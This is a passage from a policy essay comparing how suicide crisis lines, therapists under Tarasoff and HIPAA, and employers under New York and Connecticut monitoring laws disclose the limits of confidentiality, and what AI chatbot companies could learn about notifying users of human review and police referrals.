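Legislators have paid most attention to telling users that they are talking to software, which many already know. Ruth probably knows this about ChatGPT, and she will not learn from a reminder every three hours that staff may read her conversation. The fourth row is easier to defend, because most of the inferences companies announced would be wrong and access on request is a reasonable compromise. The last row is harder to defend, because a company knows what actions it has taken. The novelist has no reason to suspect that a report was made, so a right to ask is of little use to her, and in most of the United States she might not have that right.

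The EU could extend Article 50(3) to distress inferred from typed text, but require a notice only when an inference about a user can lead to human review or escalation. That limit could prevent most of the notices that users would otherwise see and soon ignore, since software analyses the tone of text almost everywhere, from product reviews to customer emails. The notice should also name the review or escalation that could follow, which Article 50(3) does not require even for voice. State legislators could make a smaller change by adding human reviews, alerts to relatives and police referrals to the totals that companies already have to count.

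## Crisis lines: confidentiality and rescue without consent

Crisis lines had to deal with disclosure long before chatbots existed. They invite people to talk about suicide in confidence, yet many will send the police or an ambulance to a caller who has asked them not to. The main US network publishes detailed rules for that decision. None of the six AI companies in Cheon and colleagues' comparison has published detailed rules for police referrals. The network's rules are less clear about what to tell the caller when a counsellor applies them.

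### What callers can learn in advance

That network is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, made up of more than 200 independent centres and administered by the nonprofit Vibrant Emotional Health. In its August 2026 confidentiality statement, 988 Lifeline explains that "confidential" means it protects what people share and restricts who can see it, not that they are anonymous. Callers need not give a name or location, but counsellors take notes and centres keep the records for at least three years. Confidentiality has several exceptions, one of which allows a centre to share identifying information when someone is at imminent risk of harm.

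In September 2024, 988 Lifeline's *Terms of Service* stated that contacting 988 did not create legal doctor-patient confidentiality, and that 988 could give identifying information to the authorities "at our sole discretion", a phrase Anthropic also uses in its terms. A caller might also get a bill for the ambulance. People had to accept the terms each time they texted or used the web chat, but the terms described no such step for people who phoned. Under 988 Lifeline's *Privacy Policy*, using the service counted as consent.

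Samaritans, which runs helplines in the UK and Ireland, discloses exceptions alongside its promise of confidentiality. In *What to expect when you talk to us*, it describes the service as confidential "in most situations and for most people" and links to a page where it explains that it may tell someone else if a caller can't make decisions about their own safety. This applies to every child and some adults, such as those who don't understand the risks or who lose consciousness during the call. Samaritans therefore appears to respect a refusal of help from an adult who understands the danger, whereas 988 can override the refusal because of the danger itself.

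Samaritans can act only if it has information that identifies the caller. According to Samaritans' *Privacy Statement* (2025), volunteers can't see callers' phone numbers, but the charity stores them in masked form and can unmask them through an official process, for example after a police request. It also monitors how often people make contact, and a high volume can automatically trigger a plan that limits their access. Samaritans says it makes every effort to explain these limits, but Hunt reports in *The Samaritans* that the charity has admitted setting them without clearly warning frequent callers that they could be cut off. Even a service that is careful about confidentiality can leave people unaware of its automated monitoring.

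Trans Lifeline, a peer support line run by trans people, rejects rescue without consent. Its *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* lists three circumstances in which the line will call the authorities: the caller asks, there is a credible threat to someone else, or child abuse laws require it. A shorter notice, *Why to not call the police on trans people in crisis*, promises callers in crisis that the line will not call unless they ask, and omits the other two circumstances. The shorter notice is easier to remember, but a caller who relied on it could wrongly believe that the line would not call the authorities if she threatened someone.

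Stand with Trans' directory, the *Trans Lifeline Library*, marks helplines with a plus sign if they never contact emergency services without permission, and with an asterisk if they make exceptions for threats to others or for minors. This lets people choose a line by its policy without having to read its terms.

### From the first question to a dispatch

Suppose Ruth phones 988 instead of writing to a chatbot. Two 988 Lifeline documents set out what should happen: the *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) and its supplemental guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*.

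1. Within about five minutes, the counsellor asks whether Ruth has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days and whether she has done anything to harm herself today.
2. If she has had such thoughts, the counsellor assesses her desire to die, her intent, her capability and her "buffers", meaning whatever helps to protect her.
3. If she seems to be at imminent risk, they try to agree on the least invasive way to keep her safe. Her sister might come over, or a mobile crisis team of mental health workers might visit.
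4. If they can't agree and the danger remains, or if an attempt is already under way, the counsellor must request emergency services with or without her consent. Ideally, a supervisor approves this first.
5. The centre checks that the responders reached her. A supervisor then reviews the decision, ideally within 72 hours, and considers whether something less invasive would have worked.

Crisis Text Line, a US service whose volunteers answer by text message, follows a similar sequence. According to Crisis Text Line (2020), a clinical supervisor, not the volunteer, makes the decision and passes the necessary information to 911.

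Much depends on the word "imminent", which the 988 guide defines as a close connection in time between a person's present state and actions that could lead to suicide. In *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, a study of 988's data, Vibrant's research director concedes that two counsellors may judge the same situation differently (Drapeau, 2024). The study cites an earlier argument that any prediction of imminent suicide is illusory because suicide risk can change from minute to minute. OpenAI relies on the same word in its policy on police referrals, and its reviewers can't ask the user questions to resolve their doubts.

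### Whether the caller knows that help is coming

If a caller has not agreed to a rescue, the 988 policy does not state whether the counsellor should reveal that emergency services are on their way. Many of these callers will have heard that a dispatch is possible, because the supervisor's checklist includes whether the counsellor tried to get consent. But someone who has just said no could reasonably think that her answer settled the matter.

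Trans Lifeline's *Crisis Hotlines & Transgender Callers* (2023) claims that most hotline policies forbid counsellors to tell callers about an active dispatch. Trans Lifeline campaigns against dispatch without consent, and the 988 policy contains no such ban. A counsellor might still stay silent because a caller who knew could hang up, leave the building or act before anyone arrives. But a caller who isn't expecting the police may panic when they arrive, and may never trust a helpline again.

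Some British services have decided to tell callers when they intervene. Self Injury Support promised in 2024 that it would always tell callers when it was contacting emergency services, and acknowledged that this might be frightening. Missing People's *Confidentiality for service users* commits the charity to trying to discuss its reasons with callers, because they "have a right to know" about action that will affect them. Both services describe acting when callers have identified themselves, and these callers may be more willing to accept help than people a service has to trace. The promises show that telling callers is workable, but not that it would be safe in every case.

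### How often rescue happens

Drapeau's figures come from centres that reported data between 2019 and 2023. The "not found" row covers dispatches where responders could not locate the person and the records do not show whether she had consented.

| | Local centres | National back-up centres |
|---|---|---|
| Calls answered | 1,968,317 | 1,155,584 |
| Dispatch with consent | 16,779 (0.9%) | 10,125 (0.9%) |
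| Dispatch without consent | 16,402 (0.8%) | 7,281 (0.6%) |
| Person not found | 5,578 (0.3%) | 2,051 (0.2%) |
| All dispatches | 38,759 (2.0%) | 19,457 (1.7%) |

988 Lifeline states on its public information page, *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters, and chatters*, that under 2% of calls involve emergency services and that over half of those dispatches have the caller's consent. In these data, whether over half had consent depends on whether people who were never found are counted. The share of dispatches with recorded consent is 53% if they are excluded and 46% if they are included. People who agree to a rescue usually have reason to say where they are, so many of those who weren't found may not have agreed. Some may also never have learned that anyone was looking for them.

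About one call in 130 led to a recorded dispatch without consent, which is rare for any one caller but adds up across a service of this size. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the US government's audit office, counts 19.1 million calls, texts and chats routed to 988 centres from July 2022 to September 2025. At the same rate, those contacts would have led to roughly 145,000 such dispatches. The real number is probably lower, since some contacts went unanswered, and texts and chats may differ from calls.

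Rates also vary between centres, which a national average doesn't show. In a 2007 sample of four centres, one sent emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. The data are old, and some of this gap may reflect different callers. But 988 generally routes people by approximate location, so Ruth can't pick the more cautious centre or easily find out which kind she has reached.

Crisis Text Line reports calling emergency services in about 1% of conversations. Its *A Decade of Impact* (2023) puts 3% of conversations at imminent risk and says that counsellors de-escalated 69% of those without calling emergency services. Samaritans' *Our principles* says that volunteers raised 3,790 safeguarding concerns in a single year, from which Samaritans made 1,198 referrals to outside services such as the police or ambulance. It doesn't give the total number of contacts alongside these figures,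 so they can't be converted into a comparable rate.

Low rescue rates can reflect a failure to act. Drapeau describes an evaluation from 2003 and 2004 in which researchers listened to calls at US crisis centres. Counsellors sent emergency services in only 6 of 33 suicide attempts in progress. Eight callers changed their minds, but in ten cases the counsellors started no rescue. In response, the network wrote its first guidelines on imminent risk.

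### What callers expect and what they report

Many people overestimate the likelihood of intervention. In a Pew Charitable Trusts and Ipsos poll of 5,052 US adults in April 2023, which Drapeau cites, 41% were concerned that using 988 would bring the police, 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital, and 23% that they might end up in jail (the groups overlap). CBS News reported the first two figures from this survey as around one in five each, perhaps because it counted only stronger worries. Even one in five is far higher than the actual rate of intervention. Publishing the real rates could reassure some people, though it might also alarm those who had never thought about the police.

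For some callers the fear comes from experience. Trans Lifeline surveyed about 800 trans people in October 2015. Around 70% had never called a suicide hotline, and over half of those said they felt unsafe doing so in a crisis. About a quarter of all respondents had dealt with police or emergency staff because of a crisis call, and one in five had been held involuntarily in psychiatric care. These figures need caution because Trans Lifeline does not explain how it recruited respondents. Since only about 30% had called a hotline, some of the encounters with police or emergency staff may have followed calls that other people made about respondents. Trans Lifeline also does not say how many of the involuntary holds followed a call to a hotline.

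Trans Lifeline's later study, *The Problem with 988* (2024), draws on a survey of hotline users and interviews with them, and calls for an end to interventions without consent. Interviews can show how a rescue goes wrong and how it harms someone, but not how often that happens. Trans Lifeline also had a settled position on the question when it designed the study.

The 988 network accepts much of the criticism. 988 Lifeline's *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of* (2024) warns that police encounters can injure or kill people in distress, and that involuntary interventions can cause trauma and shame and deter people from seeking help again. It also calls the effectiveness of police responses to suicide risk questionable. It defends rescue on the grounds that most suicidal people are ambivalent about dying, distress narrows their view of the alternatives, and psychosis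 or drugs can impair their judgement.

These arguments make a good case for intervening when someone has already begun an attempt, since delay could be fatal and there may be no later chance to ask what they want. They are weaker when the only evidence is a counsellor's prediction. Trans Lifeline says that callers open up once it has assured them it will not call anyone, but it publishes no outcome figures to support its claim of better results. Neither organisation compares people who were rescued with similar callers who were not. Research on patients who hide suicidal thoughts from their clinicians is more informative about the effect on openness.

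### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Confidentiality also concerns what happens to a conversation after it ends. In January 2022, Politico reported that Crisis Text Line had shared anonymised data from its conversations with Loris, a company it had spun off and partly owned. Loris used the data to develop software for customer service staff.

Crisis Text Line replied that it had removed identifying details and that every texter had given informed consent, because its terms disclosed the sharing and people accepted them before reaching a counsellor. Jessica Rich, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, countered that the sharing went against what distressed people expect when they contact a charity. Within days, Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data.

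The defence had some merit, since removing names lowers the risk to each texter and a charity can do useful research with such data. But few people in crisis are likely to study terms of service before asking for help, and accepting them to reach a counsellor is hardly a free choice. Anonymisation also doesn't address the objection about purpose. Under contextual integrity, the theory that Cheon and colleagues apply to police referrals, the texters' words moved from a care setting to a commercial one. A texter might gladly let a charity use her conversation to train counsellors but still object to a company using it to help handle complaints about late deliveries.

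Crisis Text Line now explains its data practices more plainly. Its *Privacy Policy* (2026) opens with a short summary stating that the service keeps a record of each conversation and may share identifying information to help prevent death or serious injury. In *Your Digital Rights*, the service promises to make its terms easy to understand and lets people request deletion by texting a single word. But that right covers identifiable data, and the data in the Loris affair were anonymised.

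Broad permissions to use data remain elsewhere despite the affair. In September 2024, the 988 privacy policy allowed the network to use de-identified data "without restriction in any way allowed by law". The newer confidentiality statement lists narrower purposes, such as evaluating the quality of the service, and commits the network to them. Removing the broad clause would be simpler than expecting callers to work out which document prevails.

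### What carries over to chatbots

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) compares crisis care with the practices of AI companies. It was the primer for a workshop that the nonprofit Partnership on AI held in March 2026 at OpenAI's New York offices. People whom Saltz and Leibowicz consulted told them that some people who have lived with suicidal thoughts avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary psychiatric hold. One participant suggested treating chatbots as "gatekeepers", a suicide prevention term for ordinary people who learn to ask about suicide and guide someone to help.

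The role suits a chatbot better than an emergency service's role would, partly because users may not have come to it for help in a crisis. 988 justifies overriding a refusal partly on the grounds that a person who calls a suicide prevention service has shown some wish to live. Ruth may have opened ChatGPT to plan a meal and started to confide in it an hour later. She has not made the choice that 988 treats as evidence of ambivalence about dying, and she has had less reason to expect a rescue. A company that wanted to send emergency services to its users would need a stronger justification than a crisis line has, and a much more prominent notice.

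Chatbot users also have less control than crisis line callers over whether they can be found. A caller can withhold her name and address from Samaritans until she decides to trust the volunteer. Many chatbot users gave the company an email address or payment details when they signed up, long before they had anything sensitive to say. Because the company already knows who they are, advice to "share only what you want to share" gives them less protection.

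The crisis lines' habit of asking questions is worth copying. When a 988 counsellor asks Ruth directly about suicide, she knows that someone is assessing her and can correct a misunderstanding, whereas a classifier scores her without telling her. A chatbot that asked what a user meant before the company took any further step would make the assessment visible, and one reply might be enough to show that the novelist is not at risk. If reviewers may read the answer, the chatbot should not imply that it will stay private.

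AI companies could also adopt 988's supervisory reviews. If they publish totals for alerts and police referrals, they should state how many had the user's agreement and, given the dispute over the 53% figure, define what counts as agreement.

As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that reported self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to a human supporter. Companies instead referred people to outside services. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that clinicians prefer a "warm handoff", in which one provider personally introduces the patient to the next, and that how a referral is made matters as much as the number given. A referral also puts Ruth under different rules. OpenAI has said that it does not refer self-harm cases to the police, but the helpline that ChatGPT recommends may send police to her.

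Saltz and Leibowicz reproduce a chatbot reply that describes 988 and other services as "free, confidential, and available 24/7" without mentioning exceptions. A link beneath the number could lead to a fuller answer: "You don't have to give your name. Counsellors contact emergency services on fewer than 2 in 100 calls, usually when they believe a life is in immediate danger, and sometimes without the caller's agreement." Companies should test that wording before using it, since even an accurate sentence about the police could stop someone from calling. The linked page could also list any available line with a different policy, as the Stand with Trans directory does.

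## Therapists: stating the limits of confidentiality and the duty to warn

Therapists usually meet their clients before any emergency, so they can explain what they keep private, answer questions and return to the subject when it matters. A crisis line, by contrast, may have only a few minutes with someone who may never call again. Since the 1970s, many American therapists have had a legal duty to act when a client seriously threatens someone. Some legal scholars now want a similar duty for AI companies.

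### What therapists explain, and when

The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) requires psychologists to discuss the limits of confidentiality at the start of the relationship, unless this is not feasible or would do harm, and again when circumstances change. In therapy, they must also give clients a chance to ask questions. They can disclose a confidence if the client consents. Without consent, they can do so only if the law requires it, or permits it for a purpose such as protecting the client or someone else from harm.

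British rules are similar. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy's ethical framework commits members to telling clients in advance about any reasonably foreseeable limits to confidentiality. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, including psychiatrists, expects a doctor who is going to disclose information without consent to tell the patient first if practicable and safe.

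Suppose Ruth starts seeing a therapist, who explains at the first session that their conversations are private, but that the therapist may have to involve others if a life is in serious danger. Two months later, Ruth mentions that she has been thinking about dying. The therapist reminds her of that limit, asks what she means and suggests that they phone Ruth's sister together. The therapist considers contacting someone without Ruth's agreement only if she refuses and the danger remains serious.

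Ruth can also ask her therapist, "If I tell you I've thought about suicide, will you call someone?" Few privacy policies answer that question. The therapist's answer is usually no for thoughts alone. Ruth then knows roughly where the threshold is without learning exactly what would trigger a call, and she may be more willing to talk as a result. AI companies could publish an equally direct answer.

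*The Tarasoff Rule*, a review of American therapists' duties and training, recommends discussing a warning with the patient before giving it. Therapists cited in the review reported that warnings they had discussed first improved the relationship or left it unchanged, whereas warnings they had not discussed damaged it. These accounts come from therapists rather than patients, and therapists may have found it easier to speak first to patients who were already cooperative.

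Therapists can also explain the limits of confidentiality incorrectly. The review describes a survey in which 76% of psychologists chose an incorrect description of their own state's law. About 41% wrongly believed they should warn the victim and the police even when the patient seemed unlikely to act or the likelihood was uncertain. Those psychologists may have overstated the limits to their clients.

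### The Tarasoff case

In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify. The psychologist, Lawrence Moore, asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to a hospital. Officers detained him, decided he was rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then ordered that no one take further steps to confine him. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

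Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued, and the California Supreme Court ruled twice on whether they had a case. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1974), it held that therapists could have a duty to warn a person endangered by their patient. After a rehearing, the court replaced this with a broader duty in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). A therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

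The change from a duty to warn to a duty to protect matters because a therapist may be able to protect someone without breaching confidentiality, for example by persuading the patient to enter hospital. When disclosure is necessary, the court wanted therapists to make it discreetly and preserve as much of the patient's privacy as they could.

In his dissent, Justice William Clark predicted that the duty to warn would cause "a net increase in violence". He argued that some people would avoid treatment if they doubted its confidentiality, others would attend but speak less openly, and a therapist who gave a warning would destroy the trust on which treatment depends. Because many patients voice threats and few carry them out, he expected the duty to harm far more people than it could protect.

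Clark cited a survey in which five out of seven people said they would be less open with a psychiatrist who had not assured them of confidentiality. Experiments on candour are a better test, because the survey shows only what people expect they would do. Clark also cited 989 patients whom psychiatrists had judged too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals. A court ruling forced their transfer to ordinary ones, and in the first year only seven did anything serious enough to be sent back. Most of the 989 remained in hospital, which may have kept the number low, but the psychiatrists had still greatly overestimated the danger.

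The majority called it speculative to predict that patients would stay away. It also questioned whether therapy works only if potentially violent patients don't know their therapist can disclose a threat. California had already removed legal privilege from such threats in 1965, so a promise of complete secrecy would have been misleading even before Tarasoff. This is a good argument against keeping patients uninformed, but it doesn't address Clark's main point, since patients who know the truth may still decide to say less.

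Justice Stanley Mosk agreed that the parents could sue, but only because the therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. He would have imposed no duty on therapists who failed to predict violence, and wrote that the majority was leading the law into "the wonderland of clairvoyance".

### State laws and danger to oneself

Other states followed California to different degrees. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit it and four that have not recognised such a duty. *The Tarasoff Rule* used an older classification, which put the numbers at 33, 11 and six respectively. The counts differ partly because states have changed their laws, and perhaps also because some court rulings are hard to classify.

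An accurate explanation to a client therefore depends on where she lives:

| State law | States, by Lior's count | What a therapist could tell a client |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 29 | "If you seriously threaten someone I can identify, I have to act to protect them." |
| Permissive | 17 | "If you seriously threaten someone, I'm allowed to tell others, and I'll use my judgment." |
| None | 4 | "State law doesn't settle this, so let me tell you what I would do." |

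The rules also vary by state. According to *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011), the duty arises in Arizona only when a patient explicitly threatens imminent serious harm to an identifiable victim, apparently intends to carry out the threat, and is able to do so. Texas permits disclosure but does not require it. Lior explains that therapists in California can now satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

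Tarasoff concerned danger to other people. If Ruth is suicidal, her therapist already owes her reasonable care as a patient, but that duty doesn't require telling her family. A California appeals court refused to extend Tarasoff to cover suicide risk in *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a case brought by parents whose daughter had died by suicide. Therapists may still break confidence to save a patient's life, and many would if nothing else seemed likely to work.

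The distinction makes sense because a potential victim has not agreed to any risk and can't protect herself from a threat she doesn't know about. Ruth is part of the conversation, so her therapist can ask her what would help and who should know. Any notice to users should distinguish the two cases, as OpenAI does in its public statements on police referrals. A single sentence about reporting "threats of harm" could lead Ruth to expect the police when the writer meant only violence against others.

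### What US health privacy law requires

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers most therapists but generally not consumer chatbots. Its emergency rule appears in *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree*, on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A provider may disclose information if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to a person or the public. The recipient must be someone reasonably able to help, and HHS, the US health department, gives the police, relatives and the target of the threat as examples. HHS's *What constitutes a “serious and imminent” threat* leaves the assessment of the threat to health professionals.

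HIPAA permits these disclosures but does not require them. Any duty to act comes from other laws, such as those that followed Tarasoff. The emergency rule covers suicide risk as well as violence, and it does not require the provider to tell the patient before or after a disclosure.

A provider must also give patients a written privacy notice, normally by the first appointment, that describes the kinds of disclosure it may make without their permission. Patients can later ask for a list of certain disclosures from the previous six years, including emergency ones. For each, the list must give the date, the recipient, a brief description of the information and the reason. The police can have an entry temporarily withheld if revealing it would impede their work.

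When a provider reports that an adult may be a victim of abuse, neglect or domestic violence, the same regulation requires the provider to tell that person promptly, without waiting for a request. The provider does not have to do so if it believes that telling the person would put them at risk of serious harm, or if it would have to tell a representative whom it suspects of the abuse.

AI companies could adapt this rule for their own reports. It makes notice the default, allows an exception for danger and covers cases where the person who would normally receive the notice may be the abuser. The comparison is imperfect because a suspected victim is less likely than a suspected attacker to respond to the notice with violence. Companies would therefore have to wait longer before notifying people they report as threats.

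### Edwards's study of homicide

Clark's prediction went without a good statistical test for decades. The economist Griffin Edwards attempted one in his 2011 dissertation and published the result in *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014). He found that laws requiring therapists to warn raised the homicide rate by 5%, or 0.4 killings per 100,000 people a year.

The dissertation compares homicide rates across the states from 1981 to 2003. States adopted their laws in different years, so Edwards could compare the change in each state's rate after its law with changes elsewhere. His model controlled for fixed differences between states, nationwide changes and each state's own trend, as well as factors such as unemployment, police spending and cocaine use.

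Some of his checks support the result. The increase was about seven percentage points larger when the killer and victim were not strangers, which is when a therapist is most likely to be able to identify the target. The laws did not appear to affect car theft, robbery or manslaughter. Permissive laws had no statistically significant effect on homicide.

Edwards suggests that some patients avoid therapy, some attend but hide violent thoughts, and some therapists turn away risky clients. He cites surveys in which 25% of therapists, and later 60%, reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss such thoughts. He also warns that therapists had a reason to exaggerate the harm, because duty-to-warn laws exposed them to lawsuits.

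The study has several weaknesses:

- It contains no data on what happened in therapy. Edwards can't tell which of his three explanations is right, or whether the additional killers had ever considered seeing a therapist.
- California adopted its duty in 1976, before his data begin, so the 5% figure doesn't measure what Tarasoff did in the state where it was decided.
- The effect is surprisingly large. Edwards cites British research that attributes about 10% of homicides to people with recent contact with mental health services. If that share held in the United States, a 5% rise in all homicides would equal a 50% rise in killings by this group, unless many of the additional killers had stayed away from treatment altogether.
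- Homicide rose and fell sharply in these years for reasons that researchers still dispute. Economists have also shown since then that this method can mislead when states adopt a law at different times and its effects change over the years.

The estimate has also changed. Behar (2010) reposted the summary of an earlier draft under the title *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*, a figure almost twice the published one. Research on gun laws gives another reason for caution. *Estimating the Effect of U.S. Concealed Carry Laws on Homicide* reanalysed one influential result and found that it depended heavily on a few observations. Edwards got similar results after leaving out the states with the most extreme figures, but his study would need an independent reanalysis with newer methods before policymakers could rely on it heavily.

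Even if the 5% figure is right, it measures the effect of a legal duty, not of telling patients about it. The whole increase could come from therapists refusing risky clients, without any patient being told about the duty. In the permissive states, therapists can also break confidence and should also tell clients so, yet Edwards found no clear increase there. His estimate was too imprecise to rule one out, but the pattern fits the idea that fear of liability does more harm than telling clients about the limits of confidentiality.

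*Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (Edwards, 2013) found about 9% more teenage suicides in states with duty-to-warn laws and no effect among adults. Since the laws concern threats to others, teenagers would have to be reacting to a more general fear that therapists will tell someone. That is plausible for teenagers who worry about their parents finding out, but the study doesn't show that it happened.

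### A similar duty for AI companies

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues that AI companies should have a limited duty to protect or warn. Tarasoff required therapists to act because they had special knowledge of a danger and a relationship with the person who posed it. She thinks courts could extend this reasoning to a company and its users. She would start with conversations that automated systems have already flagged. The duty might require a company to restrict an account or, in extreme cases, to alert the authorities or an emergency contact.

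Her main example is *Gavalas v. Google*, a lawsuit that a father filed in March 2026 after his son's suicide. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, but the company never restricted it. Under Lior's approach, a court would ask whether those flags obliged Google to act. That is a simpler question than whether the chatbot was a defective product, but her approach would extend Tarasoff to self-harm, which California's courts have declined to do.

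Lior thinks the duty may suit AI companies better than therapists because users have weaker rights to confidentiality. This removes a legal obstacle to the duty, but it also makes notice more important, since chatbot users, unlike therapy clients, may not have heard about the limits before they confide. Lior does not propose a notice for users, but she suggests that they might need to name an emergency contact, which would at least show them that the company may contact someone.

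In Tarasoff, the duty to warn depended on a special relationship as well as knowledge of the danger. The campus police knew about the threat and had questioned Poddar, but the court held that they had no duty to warn because they lacked a special relationship with him or his victim. A company whose chatbot helps someone plan meals seems closer to the police than to a therapist in this respect. The case for a duty is stronger when a company sells its product as therapy. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty* discusses an article that proposes a Tarasoff duty for such apps, and calls the argument legally plausible. A therapy app that took on the duty should also explain the limits of confidentiality before the first conversation, as a therapist would.

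AI companies that want the legal protections given to therapy can't easily reject the obligations that come with them. Sam Altman has suggested that conversations with AI might deserve the kind of legal privilege that protects therapy. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, replied that this protection does not necessarily hold when harm is pending, according to Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026). If users ever gain such a privilege, companies should tell them about its exceptions at the same time.

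A therapist sees a limited number of clients, while a company may have hundreds of millions of users. Lior worries that a broad duty would encourage mass surveillance, or else lead companies to stop monitoring so that they could plead ignorance, though she expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance. The majority's rule would make companies liable for dangers they should have noticed, which gives them a reason to scan everything, while Mosk's would make them liable only for dangers they have recognised, which gives them a reason to look less. A rule that applies once a human reviewer has judged a threat serious would limit the incentive to scan everything, but legislators would have to deal with the incentive to look less separately, perhaps by setting minimum standards for monitoring. Users should be told which rule applies, because it determines how much of their writing the company has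 a reason to examine.

**False positives.** The court in Tarasoff called unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for lives saved. The risk of unnecessary warnings is much higher when software screens everyone. Suppose ten in every million users pose a serious threat, and a classifier flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. For every million users, it would flag about 10,000 people, of whom nine would pose a serious threat. Reviewers would have to find those nine. Under a legal duty to warn, the company could be sued for missing one of them but would rarely be sued for reporting a harmless user, so reviewers would have a reason to over-report. The duty would therefore strengthen the case for telling people after they have been reported.

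Therapists are legally held to the standards of their profession, but no comparable profession sets standards for people who review chatbot conversations. Lior doubts that reviewers have the expertise to anticipate violence, which even trained therapists struggle to do. Therapists can also ask what a client meant, watch her reaction and see her again, while a reviewer usually has only the text. Companies could narrow this gap by having clinicians make the most serious decisions. Users should know whether the person deciding has clinical training, since the phrase "a trained reviewer" doesn't specify what kind of training.

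These objections are strong reasons not to copy Tarasoff in full, particularly the part that makes therapists liable for dangers they failed to recognise. A narrower duty would be easier to defend. It would require the company to take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person once qualified reviewers have concluded that a user seriously threatens that person. The company could then explain this to every user as briefly as a therapist does: "If our reviewers believe you are about to seriously hurt someone, we must act, and that may mean telling the police. We respond differently when someone talks about suicide, and here is what we do."

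## Employers: notice of monitoring and the EU ban on emotion recognition at work

Employees who dislike being monitored usually have to accept it or look for another job, whereas a therapy client who dislikes the limits on confidentiality can look for another therapist. Several US states require employers to tell staff that monitoring may happen. European courts and regulators also consider whether the monitoring is justified, and the EU has banned most emotion recognition at work, even when employers disclose it.

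### Notice laws in New York and Connecticut

Under *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 52-C*, a private employer that monitors calls, email or internet use must give employees written notice when it hires them, and they must acknowledge it on paper or electronically. The employer must also post the notice where staff can easily see it.

Connecticut has regulated workplace monitoring since 1998, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *Deadline Imminent for Connecticut's Expanded Electronic Monitoring Law* (2026), which also lists California, Delaware, Maine and New Jersey among the states with rules on notice, acknowledgment or consent. A new version of Connecticut's law, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Electronic Surveillance of Employees* (2026), took effect on 1 October 2026.

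| | New York | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | Private employers | Private and public employers |
| Monitoring covered | Calls, email and internet use | Most electronic collection of information about staff on the employer's premises |
| Form of notice | Written notice on hiring, and a posted notice | A posted notice; new staff also get a plain-language statement |
| Content | Monitoring may happen at any time, by any lawful means | Types of monitoring and specific locations |
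| Acknowledgment by staff | Required | Not required |
| Monitoring without notice | No exception for suspected misconduct; general system maintenance is exempt | Allowed on reasonable suspicion of certain misconduct, if monitoring may produce evidence of it |
| Maximum fine | $500, rising to $3,000 for a third offence | The same |

New York's notice is so broad that Ruth learns little from it. Her employer does not have to tell her whether it actually monitors her, what it looks for or who sees the results. She could get the same notice from a company that only checks for visits to gambling sites as from one that scores emails for signs of depression. The law also doesn't expressly require a new notice if her employer adds emotion tracking later.

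Connecticut's notice is more specific, but "monitoring of email" would probably still describe both companies. Connecticut's definition of monitoring also covers only the employer's premises, so it may not protect Ruth when she works from home. Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade* reports that emotion-reading tools are already appearing in fast-food headsets and video meetings, and warns that employers may not have to tell staff about them.

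The most useful part of Connecticut's law is the requirement that employers give new staff a statement explaining which prohibited activities they may monitor without notice. These activities are breaches of the law, violations of the legal rights of the employer or its staff, and conduct that creates a hostile workplace. Staff therefore know in advance what can lead to secret monitoring, even though they aren't told when it happens. AI companies could similarly explain to users in advance when they may delay telling them about a report to the police.

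Connecticut's exception does not list distress, so an employer could not use it to scan secretly for suicide risk. A separate exception for security and employee safety lets employers withhold the location of monitoring, but not the type.

### Whether a notice helps someone who can't refuse

*Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) reports interviews with 15 US workers, six of whom knew that their employers used software to infer their emotions. Only one of the six mentioned being asked for consent. He worked in a call centre that tracked staff through their webcams, and he said everyone had to sign the consent form to keep their jobs. A colleague who did not sign had to leave.

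A signature obtained this way shows that the worker received the form, but not that she agreed to it freely. New York's acknowledgment has the same limit, and it may help the employer more than the worker because the employer can produce it in a dispute.

A notice can still be useful to someone who can't refuse. Ruth could call a helpline from her own phone instead of searching for one on her work laptop. A union could object to the monitoring, and a regulator could investigate it. But all three need to know what the employer is doing. If the notice covers everything, Ruth's safest response is to assume her employer sees everything, including a search for a therapist that nobody would have looked at.

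### Why notice is not enough in Europe

The leading European case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Bărbulescu v. Romania*. Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer in charge of sales at a Romanian company, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer clients. The company monitored the account for nine days in July 2007. When he denied using it for personal messages, the company showed him a 45-page transcript, and it later dismissed him.

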